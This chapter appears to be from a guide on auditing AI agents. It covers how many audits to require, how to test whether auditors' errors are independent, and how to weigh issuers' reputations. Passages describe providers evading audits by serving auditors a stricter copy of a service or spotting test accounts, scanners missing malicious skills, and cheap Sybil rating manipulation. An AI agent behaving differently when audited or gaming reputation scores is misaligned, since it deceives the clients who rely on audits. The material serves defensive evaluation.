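Providers should still be able to repair a fault and try again, since that is much of the purpose of an audit. But even a trivial edit changes the agent's hash, which would clear its record. The client can keep the old failure on record until the auditor who found the fault has tested the new version and confirmed the repair.

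### Choosing *k*

The best *k* depends first on how bad each kind of error is. Sah and Stiglitz express this as one number, β, the expected loss from accepting every bad candidate divided by the expected gain from accepting every good one. The client should accept an agent only if its audit results are at least β times as likely for a good agent as for a bad one.

Suppose 90% of the available translation agents are accurate enough for contracts. A good one saves the company $20,000, and a bad one costs it $2 million through a mistranslated clause. Then β = (0.1 × 2,000,000) / (0.9 × 20,000), or about 11. With the earlier error rates of 10% and 5%, three passes out of three are 857 times as likely for a good agent as for a bad one. Two passes and a failure are only five times as likely, which is below β, so the company should require all three passes. If the agent will translate hotel reviews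 instead and a bad one costs $40,000, β falls to 0.22 and two passes out of three are enough.

The price of an audit then determines how many to buy. For each number of audits in the contract example, this table shows the best *k* and the expected gain per agent considered.

| Rule | Gain before audit costs | Gain at $1,000 an audit | Gain at $5,000 an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | $14,200 | $12,200 | $4,200 |
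| 3 of 3 | $15,200 | $12,200 | $200 |
| 3 of 4 | $17,000 | $13,000 | −$3,000 |
| 4 of 5 | $17,500 | $12,500 | −$7,500 |

If audits cost $1,000 each, the company does best to buy four and accept agents that pass at least three. At $5,000 each, it should buy two and require agents to pass both. Relying on a single audit would lose money even if the audit were free, because one in ten bad agents would get through. The table also fits a more general result from Sah and Stiglitz, that the best *k* rises with the number of evaluators, but more slowly than that number does.

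Correlation between auditors' errors can make audits not worth buying. If *r* is 0.3 for both kinds of error, the gain from the 2-of-2 rule falls from $14,200 to $9,100, which is less than the $10,000 price of two audits. The company would then do better to keep its contracts away from outside agents. Even one level 1 audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, would cost far more than a single client in this position could justify.

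Running the audits one at a time saves some money. Böttcher and colleagues show that a client reaches the same verdict with fewer tests if it stops once the outcome is settled. Under a 2-of-2 rule, an agent that fails its first audit doesn't need a second. The saving is only about 7% in the contract example, since most agents pass the first audit, but it grows if the cheapest audit comes first.

A client can usefully require only as many agreeing audits as there are competent auditors. An auditor is useful only if good agents pass its audits more often than bad ones do, and not all scanners meet that standard. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) reports a test of three scanners on skills from sources excluded from the benchmark's training data. Cisco's scanner detected 2.5% of the malicious skills, and the static version of SkillSpector detected none. SkillFortify detected 25.3% but also flagged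 49.9% of harmless skills. Malicious skills therefore passed SkillFortify more often than harmless ones did, so a clean result in this test was a reason for more suspicion.

Other scanners do much better. Yang and colleagues tested six on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best overall, skill-vetter running on Qwen3.6, missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. ClawHub's own rule-based engine never blocked a harmless skill but missed 92.6% of the malicious ones, so its approval would add little evidence in any vote. The static version of SkillSpector detected 52% of the malicious skills in this test but none in *MaliciousSkillBench*, so a miss rate measured on one collection may not hold on another.

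The price of a scan is a poor guide to its accuracy. Skill-vetter cost about 51 cents a scan with GPT-5.4 and flagged 30.8% of harmless skills. With Qwen3.6, it cost about a tenth of a cent a scan and was more accurate overall.

Correlation also reduces the number of auditors that a client effectively has. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) sets out one estimate, in which *n* auditors with average correlation *r* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this formula to nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391 and gets 2.18 effective judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The formula is only a rough guide to how often auditors all miss the same bad agent. If two auditors each miss 10% of bad agents and *r* = 0.3, the formula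 makes them worth 1.54 independent auditors, which suggests that both miss the same 2.9% of bad agents. The exact figure is 3.7%.

The purchasing agent's whitelist has two qualified auditors for confidentiality, the security laboratory and the company's own test team. The company should require the Osaka agent to pass both audits, and should name the auditors itself instead of waiting to see which audits the firm presents. The whitelist also has two auditors for accuracy, the translators' association and the test team, so the company can use a 2-of-2 rule for contracts and accept a single pass for hotel reviews. If the work is risky enough to require three passes but only two auditors are competent, the company should give the agent less valuable work until it finds a third competent auditor, because a pass from a weak one would add little evidence.

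## Testing whether auditors are independent

The purchasing agent's company requires the Osaka agent to pass two confidentiality audits, one by the security laboratory and one by the company's own test team. The value of the second audit depends on how closely the two auditors' errors are correlated, which the company doesn't yet know.

Auditors can make the same errors without colluding. Suppose one bad agent in ten comes from a provider that both auditors want to keep as a customer. Each auditor passes 82% of those agents but only 2% of the other bad ones, so each misses 10% of bad agents overall. Even if neither auditor knows what the other decided, 6.8% of bad agents pass both audits, compared with 1% if the auditors' errors were independent.

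To test whether two auditors are independent, a client should check whether they share a paying customer, an owner, evidence, tools or an AI model.

### Owners, and Chrome's rule for log operators

An owner of two auditors can tell both to pass an agent, or give both the same manual and staff. A client can look up each auditor's shareholders and directors in company registers and ask it to name its ultimate owner. But registers can be out of date, and a shareholder may hold shares for somebody else. The certificate authority WoSign hid its purchase of StartCom from browsers that relied on both.

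Chrome judges the independence of Certificate Transparency logs by who runs them. A website certificate needs two log timestamps if it is valid for up to 180 days and three if it is valid for longer. At least two of the timestamps must come from logs with different operators. Google maintains the list of accepted logs and records who runs each one. The list can also include former operators and the dates they stopped, because Chrome considers who ran the log when it issued the timestamp. Until 2022 Chrome used a cruder rule that required one log run by Google and one run by anyone else.

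Software can apply this rule easily by comparing names on a list that people maintain. The rule protects against one dishonest operator but not against two that cooperate, even when a certificate has three timestamps. It also depends only on who runs each log. Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt, for example, count as different operators, but both have run logs on Trillian, software that Google wrote, so one bug could affect both.

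The company can write a similar rule for audits, requiring the two audits to come from different groups of companies. It keeps a dated register of which group each auditor belongs to. For a leak test on 4 December, it checks who owned the auditor on that date. If nobody can confirm who owns an auditor, its audit doesn't count towards the two.

### Who pays

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

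- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees. Factories in the other group reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges took a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees an audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

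Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new arrangement made such false reports 80% less likely. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one. The difference therefore didn't come from picking better auditors, so a client can't rely on an auditor's good character without also checking who paid for the audit.

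The existing system's safeguards did not prevent the 29%. An audit firm could serve a factory for at most three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Without re-checks, for example, a better-paid auditor could still take bribes, and re-checks do little if a factory can still choose an auditor known to be lenient. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. But the basic conflict of interest is the same for AI agents, and a client can re-run a leak test much as the engineers repeated a pollution reading.

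For each audit, the client can ask who chose the auditor, what it charged, and how much of its income comes from that provider. A very low fee is a warning sign. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors charging 24,000 were probably not taking all the measurements. A client that can see all of an auditor's results should also check whether an unusual number barely pass, since many of the false readings in Gujarat fell just inside the legal limit. Bribes and promises of future work will rarely appear in any document the client sees.

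### When the second verdict follows the first

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans and bonds into securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in slices. The safest slices had the top rating, AAA, often from both of the largest rating agencies, Moody's and S&P. Investors accepted slightly lower returns on slices with both ratings, as if the extra rating were a useful second opinion.

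A second credit rating may not have been an independent check on the first. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) examined 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that AAA slices with two ratings defaulted more often than those with one. After adjusting for year of issue and asset type, the odds of default for CDOs with a single rating were 0.28 times those for CDOs with two.

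Moody's and S&P's published ratings almost always matched. Of the CDO debt that at least one of them rated AAA, both rated 96.3% AAA, measured by value. Their underlying models differed much more. Across 716 CDOs with detailed records, the two agencies' estimates of the assets' default probability differed by 30.3% on average. When Moody's model supported 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P typically approved about 7% more than its own model supported. In the opposite case, Moody's exceeded its own model by about 3.5%. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other directly, but a banker could tell one what the other was planning. CDOs with larger upward adjustments later suffered larger downgrades, which suggests that the adjustments were unjustified.

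Other studies disagree about whether a second rating helped. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that slices with one rating were more likely to be downgraded. Griffin and colleagues point out that this analysis used data ending in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades, and covered the securities inside CDOs instead of the CDOs themselves. Owlett's student thesis (2016) repeated Griffin and colleagues' study with post-crisis data and found fewer downgrades among CDOs with two ratings. Only 11.1% of the CDOs in the original study had a single rating, and banks may have sought second ratings for their weaker deals. The adjustments are stronger evidence of dependence than the default rates, because they show each agency moving towards the other's more lenient view.

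A client can make it harder for two auditors to match their results by having each sign its result and lodge it with a third party before seeing the other's. If an auditor later changes its verdict, the client will have both versions and can ask why. A provider could still privately tell one auditor about the other's early impressions.

### The same evidence

Two honest auditors can reach the same wrong verdict if the provider misleads them both. For example, the Osaka firm might give the laboratory and the test team accounts on a copy of its service that has stricter filters than the live one. Both auditors could send hundreds of hostile prompts and accurately report finding no leaks. The live service might still leak every day, and comparing the two reports would never reveal it.

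The client can require each report to list its evidence and state who collected it and when. If both verdicts rest on material from the provider, the second audit mainly confirms that the auditors read the same material in the same way. At least one auditor should open an ordinary customer account without telling the provider and repeat part of the test through it. The auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls just for the visit, whereas the engineers' re-checks were unannounced.

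The provider may still detect an undercover account. A burst of hostile prompts from a new customer looks a lot like an audit, and the provider could switch on stricter filters for that account. Spreading the prompts over several weeks and mixing them with real translation work makes detection harder.

### Separate work, shared mistakes

Shared tools are fairly easy to check for. Each auditor can name its software, the versions and the source of its test prompts. If 240 of the test team's 300 hostile prompts come from a public collection that the laboratory also used, the team has added only 60 new prompts, and its audit provides much less independent evidence than it appeared to. Two products with different names may also contain the same detection rules, which their makers may not disclose.

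Even auditors with entirely separate tools can miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for everybody to find. Knight and Leveson tested this with software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers had proposed writing several versions of a critical program separately, running them side by side and trusting the majority, which assumes that the versions will fail independently.

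Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching a missile interceptor. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss it. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran another million tests on each version and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

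Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, only about 126 such tests would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Having programmers work at different universities did little to prevent shared failures. One Virginia version failed 323 tests, and one California version failed all of those tests too. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. For instance, several programmers forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order.

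Most of the programmers had little professional experience, and each program was no longer than about 1,000 lines. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. The same is likely to be true of audits. Two careful teams that have never met could easily both miss a leak that appears only when two customers upload documents with the same filename.

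### AI models that judge alike

Many auditors now use language models to read logs and judge an agent's answers. Two auditors that use the same model may make the same mistakes, but choosing auditors that use different models may help less than a client would hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In another set of 349 models, pairs with the same architecture also agreed more.

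Two of the 71 models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. If two auditors had used these models and told a client which ones they used, the client would have seen different names and suppliers and had no reason to suspect a link.

A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

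In the test by Manrique and colleagues, a majority vote of 15 models was more accurate than 11 of them. The models' average accuracy was about 0.746, and a client that didn't know which was best would have gained from voting, so the paper's conclusion that voting "does not help" is too strong. The vote was less accurate than the best model, but this doesn't by itself prove that errors were correlated, because the vote gave the weakest model, which scored 0.577, the same weight as the best. A better comparison is with the vote's accuracy if the same models had erred independently, which would have been about 98%. Shared errors therefore lowered the vote's accuracy by roughly 14 percentage points. A few of the hardest questions were unfair, for example because they referred to a document that the models didn't have, but too few to explain the gap.

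Neither study measures exactly what a client needs to know, which is how often two auditors are wrong at the same time. When auditors judge a bad agent, the only possible wrong verdict is a pass, so two mistaken auditors always agree. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often both models were wrong in pairs of open models that judged the same true and false claims. They took the verdicts partly from the models' written answers and partly from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

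With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but this share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. How often both models err depends on the accuracy of each as well as on the correlation, and a model from a different family may be less accurate. A client should therefore put accuracy ahead of using different families when it chooses models.

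Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The client separately gives each model two opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both must share an error. For the Osaka agent, the statements could be "this log contains another customer's text" and "this log contains no other customer's text". The check takes little work, but it misses every case in which both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one. When the researchers corrected for a bias towards answering yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers.

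An AI auditor can also share errors with the agent it examines. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it would have made the same ones. If the Osaka agent and the laboratory's judge run on the same model, the judge may accept the agent's misreading of a clause. The client can ask which model each one uses, although a company that builds its product on someone else's model may decline to say.

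### Questions before an audit counts

The company can begin with five questions to each auditor and require signed answers as a condition of staying on its whitelist.

| Question | Treat two audits as one if |
|---|---|
| Who owned you on the date of the audit? | Both belong to the same group, or the company can't confirm an owner |
| Who chose you, who paid, and what share of your income comes from that payer? | The provider chose and paid both auditors |
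| What evidence did you collect yourself? | Both verdicts rest on evidence from the provider |
| Which tools and test sets did you use? | Most of the tests came from the same source |
| Which AI models judged the results, and did a person check them? | The same model gave both verdicts and nobody checked them |

The requirement in the second row is strict, since providers commonly choose and pay their own auditors. The company could relax it for hotel reviews. For confidential contracts, it can name the auditors itself and have the provider pay into a fund run by a neutral body, such as a translation council. The laboratory and the test team already meet this requirement, because the Osaka firm doesn't pay the test team.

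Auditors may lie, but a signed lie at least gives the company a clear reason to remove them. Even honest answers don't rule out shared failures. The students in the missile experiment could have answered every question truthfully and still written programs that failed together.

### Planting faults and counting joint misses

To find out how often two auditors miss the same faults, the company can plant some and see who finds them. A test for confidentiality could work like this:

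1. Engineers who belong to neither audit team build a translation agent and make 100 faulty copies, each with a different leak. They also make 50 clean copies, so that an auditor can't score well by failing everything.
2. Both auditors receive all 150 copies in random order and don't learn how many are faulty. Any practice examples should differ between the auditors, for the same reason that Knight and Leveson gave every program different acceptance tests.
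3. Each auditor lodges its verdicts before seeing the other's.
4. The company counts the faults that the laboratory missed, those that the test team missed, and those that both missed.

Suppose the laboratory misses 12 of the 100 faults and the test team misses 15, including 7 of the laboratory's 12. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same fault 1.8 times on average, and they would share 7 or more misses in only about one in 4,700 tests. The correlation between their misses is about 0.45. The test team catches 85% of all the faults but only 5 of the 12 that the laboratory missed, which are the ones the company needs a second audit to catch.

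The company might then consider replacing the test team with one of two other firms that took the same test.

| Second auditor | Faults it missed | Of these, also missed by the laboratory | Correlation with the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test team | 15 | 7 | 0.45 |
| Firm A | 40 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Firm B | 5 | 4 | 0.48 |

Firm A's errors are almost unrelated to the laboratory's, while firm B's are more closely related to the laboratory's than the test team's are. But firm B is so accurate that only four faults get past both it and the laboratory. The difference between four and five missed faults is too small to mean much, so the company should also compare how many clean copies each firm wrongly failed. It would be a mistake to choose firm A just because its errors are the least correlated with the laboratory's.

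A small test can easily fail to detect correlation between auditors. If two auditors each miss 10% of faults with a correlation of 0.3, a test with 20 faults has a 47% chance of containing none that both miss. With 100 faults, the company could treat three or more joint misses as a warning. That rule would flag the correlated pair about 72% of the time and wrongly flag an independent pair about 8% of the time. Using harder faults makes the test more sensitive because auditors miss more of them, but the result then applies only to hard faults.

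At $1,000 an audit, having two auditors examine 150 copies would cost $300,000. Putting five leaks into each faulty copy would reduce the number of copies to 30 (20 faulty and 10 clean) and the cost to $60,000. The auditors would then have to list every leak instead of stopping at the first, and one leak might hide another or lead an auditor to it. A translation council could also run the test once for all its members.

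The biggest weakness of planted faults is that somebody had to think of them. Both auditors are most likely to miss the kind of leak that nobody has imagined, and the 100 planted leaks can't include any of those. The engineers can reduce this problem by copying leaks from real incidents, including some that happened after the auditors last updated their tools. Even so, the test will probably show fewer joint misses than occur in real audits.

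Auditors who know that they are taking a test may also work harder than usual. And the test can't detect the effect of payment, because here the payer wants the truth. The audit firms in Gujarat that worked under both systems could measure pollution well, but they reported it less truthfully when the factory paid them. To detect that effect, the company has to re-check real audits. For a random 20% of the agents that each auditor passes, it could send a different team within two weeks to repeat the leak test from an ordinary customer account.

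The company should plant new faults whenever an auditor changes its main tool or AI model, since the old result may no longer apply. Until it runs the first test, it should assume the worst case for the laboratory and the test team, in which the second audit catches nothing the first one missed.

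## Weighing an issuer's reputation

A planted-fault test is too expensive for the purchasing agent's company to run on every issuer that applies to join its whitelist. Checking an issuer's reputation is cheaper, but people use "reputation" for three kinds of evidence. An issuer's record is its past verdicts compared with what later turned out to be true. Its ratings are other people's opinions of it. Its endorsements come from issuers the client already trusts.

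Suppose a laboratory in Nagoya applies to vouch for confidentiality. The company can study all three kinds of evidence about the laboratory, using a different calculation for each.

### Scoring a record

The company learns of 20 leaking agents that the Nagoya laboratory has examined. The laboratory caught 19 and missed one, a miss rate of 5%, but 20 cases are too few to take that figure at face value. A Beta estimate, named after the probability distribution behind it, allows for the small number. If the company starts by treating every miss rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its estimate after *m* misses and *c* catches is

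(*m* + 1) / (*m* + *c* + 2).

For Nagoya, this gives an estimated miss rate of 2/22, or 9.1%, with a 5% chance that the true rate is above 21%. A laboratory that missed 10 of 200 has the same raw miss rate, but its estimate is 5.4%, with a 5% chance that the true rate is above about 8%.

The starting assumption matters for short records. The formula above gives an issuer with no record a miss rate of 50%. If the company knows that the typical laboratory's miss rate is about 10%, it can instead start with one imaginary miss and nine imaginary catches. Nagoya's estimate then falls to 2/30, or 6.7%, while the estimate for the laboratory with 200 cases changes only slightly, to 5.2%.

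The count should include only agents that were actually bad, because an auditor that has correctly passed 900 good agents hasn't shown that it can catch a bad one. False alarms involve good agents, so they need a separate count.

Many misses are never discovered, so auditors' records look better than they should. Suppose an auditor examines 100 leaking agents, fails 90 and passes 10, and clients later discover only three of those 10 leaks. The auditor's visible miss rate is three in 93, or 3.2%, although the true rate is 10%.

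An issuer can also improve its reputation by choosing easy cases. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An auditor could do the same by testing only agents whose leaks are obvious. The company should therefore keep separate counts for different claims and, where it can, for easy and hard cases.

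### Why records build slowly

An auditor with no known misses may have examined few bad agents. If its true miss rate is *q*, it has a (1 − *q*)^*n* chance of catching all *n* bad agents it examines. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The last column below assumes that the laboratory tests five agents a month, that one in ten is bad, and that every bad one is eventually exposed.

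| Bad agents examined, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 20 months |
| 30 | 9.5% | 5 years |
| 100 | 3.0% | 17 years |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 years |

To show a miss rate under 1%, an auditor needs about 300 bad agents with known outcomes, or about 473 if it misses one. Few AI auditors will keep the same tools and staff long enough to accumulate that many cases, so the early cases would be weak evidence of the quality of the auditor's current work.

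Testing with planted faults is much faster. With five leaks in each copy of a test agent, 300 leaks require 60 copies, which would cost $60,000 to audit at $1,000 each. Leaks in the same copy may not be independent, so the real bound would be somewhat looser.

A short record can still expose a bad auditor. An auditor that misses 40% of bad agents has only a 0.6% chance of catching ten in a row. Ten cases can therefore distinguish a poor auditor from a decent one, but not a 2% miss rate from a 1% rate.

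### Averaging ratings

Seven clients rate the Nagoya laboratory out of 100, giving it 72, 75, 78, 80, 81, 84 and 85. The mean is 79 and the median, or middle value, is 80. If the rating system accepts any number, one hostile rating of −555 lowers the mean to zero but the median only to 79.

Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 prevents that trick, but an attacker can still shift the average more slowly by adding many fake ratings. Three fake ratings of 100 raise the mean from 79 to 86 and the median from 80 to 82.5. With eight, the fakes outnumber the honest ratings and the median jumps to 100. A trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings, fails similarly once the fakes exceed that share, so both of these robust averages protect only against a dishonest minority.

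The source of the ratings also matters. The providers that an auditor has examined know it best, but they may rate it highly because the auditor is lenient. Clients have better motives, though they seldom find out whether a verdict was right. A high average from either group may mostly reflect prompt replies and tidy reports.

### Following endorsements

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, turns endorsements into a score. The client first chooses one or more issuers that it trusts outright. Each issuer then divides its endorsement among others, in shares that add up to 1. An issuer's score is

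score(*i*) = (1 − *a*) · Σ share(*j* → *i*) · score(*j*) + *a* · start(*i*),

where the sum covers every issuer *j*, and start(*i*) is the issuer's share of the client's initial trust. Imagine somebody who begins at a trusted issuer and keeps following endorsements, but at each step has a probability *a* of returning to the start. The score is the share of time that this person spends at each issuer.

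Suppose the company trusts only its own test team outright and sets *a* to 0.2. When the walk reaches an issuer that endorses nobody, it returns to the test team. Two fake issuers endorse each other.

| Issuer | Endorses | Score | Score if Nagoya endorses a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test team | Security laboratory and second laboratory, equally | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Security laboratory | Nagoya laboratory | 0.27 | 0.14 |
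| Nagoya laboratory | Nobody | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Second laboratory | Security laboratory | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Two fakes together | Each other | 0 | 0.46 |

At first the fakes score nothing, however many there are, because no path leads to them from the test team. But if Nagoya endorses one of them, out of carelessness or for money, the walk can enter the pair and leaves only by returning to the start. The two fakes then hold 46% of the total score, and the one Nagoya endorsed scores 0.26, more than the company's own test team.

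The scores also have no meaning outside the network. Nagoya outranks the second laboratory only because the security laboratory endorses nobody else, and a score of 0.21 doesn't translate into a miss rate. The company can use such a score to decide which applicant to examine first, but not to calculate how many audits to require.

### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 provides evidence on how open ratings work in practice. It is a standard for registries of AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. One registry gives each agent an identity, another stores feedback, and a third would store independent checks of agents' work.

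For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on three chains, from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 pieces of feedback. They couldn't study the third registry because it had no confirmed deployment.

Feedback consists of a number and two optional labels, such as "trust" or "uptime". The registry accepts it from any blockchain address except those of the agent's registered owner or operator, who can open another account and submit feedback from that. The registry stores no overall score. A client chooses which reviewers and labels to include, and the registry returns the mean of the matching numbers.

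Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for treating such a score as evidence of trustworthiness, and the registries met none of them. All the ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few raters must not be able to move the score at will, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulating the score must be unprofitable.

Reviewers used the label "review" for both scores out of 5 and scores out of 100, and "revenues" for sums in the thousands. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

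A client could ignore numbers outside the range from 0 to 100. Xiong and colleagues therefore also calculated how many top ratings an attacker would need under such a limit. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with mean *m*, the attacker wants to reach a mean of *τ*, and the highest permitted rating is *v*. After *k* top ratings, the mean is (*nm* + *kv*) / (*n* + *k*). Setting this equal to *τ* and rounding up gives

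*k* = ⌈*n* · (*τ* − *m*) / (*v* − *τ*)⌉.

If Nagoya's seven ratings were in such a registry, it would take eight more ratings of 100 to raise their mean to 90. Submitting those eight on Base, the cheapest of the three chains, would cost about two cents.

Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needed only one more to reach 90. The median cost of this attack was therefore the fee for one rating, between $0.0027 and $0.055 depending on the chain. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five ratings or fewer. These calculations cover only labels that appear to use a 100-point scale. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of the attack.

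Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities, which one party controls but presents as separate people, by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's account. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
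| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of reaching a score of 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money doesn't prove common control. A platform may fund the first transaction for many unrelated customers, so the flags may include honest reviewers. But reviewers in the largest groups also behaved alike, moving through long lists of agents and giving them the same scores and labels. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

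Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged feedback was removed, that feedback had raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but lowered the median BNB agent's by 9.1. Some groups may have been testing software or filling the registry with routine entries. A client can't learn much about an agent from either.

Almost no feedback included evidence of real dealings. On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% of feedback had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. A reviewer might have paid without attaching the proof, so Xiong and colleagues also checked payment histories on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever made the type of payment that agents commonly use.

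Two other studies of Ethereum also suggest that feedback is thin and concentrated. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000 agents and found that one address had written 65.8% of their feedback, mostly under labels for trust and for whether an agent was online. Liu attributes this to automated monitoring and doesn't judge whether any of it was malicious. Only 13 of the 197 reviewers had rated more than one agent.

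In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted each agent's reviewers up to 9 June 2026. About 95% of agents had none, and 1,473 of the 1,652 agents with any reviewers had only one. A median doesn't protect an agent with one genuine rating, because two fake ratings would determine it. The robust averages that Xiong and colleagues recommend would therefore have helped few agents at that time. OB-David also notes that Ethereum's high fees may discourage feedback, and that activity is higher on other chains.

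### What carries over to issuers

Xiong and colleagues measured ratings of agents, not of the bodies that vouch for them, so the purchasing agent can't use their percentages to work out what share of the ratings given to an auditor are fake. They also had no auditors' verdicts to study, because there was no working validation registry.

If a registry let anyone rate auditors on the same terms as agents, fake ratings of auditors would be just as cheap. The motive to cheat might be stronger, because one corrupt auditor can get many bad agents accepted. An attacker willing to spend $10,000 could buy over 3.7 million ratings on Base.

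Issuers are easier to investigate than agents, however, because a client may meet thousands of unknown agents but needs only a handful of auditors, and it can check each auditor before admitting it. An auditor with an office and a registered company also has more to lose than an anonymous account. A client that does these checks has little need for ratings from strangers, and it should give them no weight unless it can identify the raters.

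### Returning under a new name

An issuer with a ruined reputation can abandon its name and key and come back as a newcomer, a tactic called whitewashing. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice mathematically for AI agents. In the model, an agent that cheats keeps the proceeds and then either carries on with a worse score or restarts with almost no record. Reputation deters cheating less if the agent can rebuild it quickly and easily.

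The usual remedy is to give all newcomers a low starting score, so that an issuer loses business if it restarts under a new identity. Suppose an established laboratory earns $40,000 a month, while clients give a newcomer only $10,000 of work a month for the first six months. Whitewashing then costs the laboratory $180,000, so a smaller bribe isn't worth taking if clients are sure to discover the fraud. But an honest newcomer loses the same $180,000 over those six months. If clients can't tell honest newcomers from whitewashers, any increase in the deterrent adds the same amount to the burden on honest newcomers.

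The purchasing agent's company can often tell a genuine newcomer from a banned issuer using a new name, because it asks who owns an issuer before admitting it. If a laboratory has the same directors as a banned one, the company can treat the two as the same issuer. This check takes some staff time and fails if the directors put somebody else's name on the new laboratory, but it lets the company keep its trial period for newcomers fairly short.

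### Buying a good record

A dishonest party can buy an identity with a good history instead of starting again. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* makes agent identities transferable, and feedback stays with the identity when its owner changes. Liu counted 1,961 transfers involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents, within about two weeks of their registration. Most happened in the first day and a half, which suggests that platforms were handing new identities to customers rather than selling old reputations.

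A client can protect itself by starting a new reputation record whenever an issuer is sold. But honest issuers then lose their history, and the client still has to learn about the sale.

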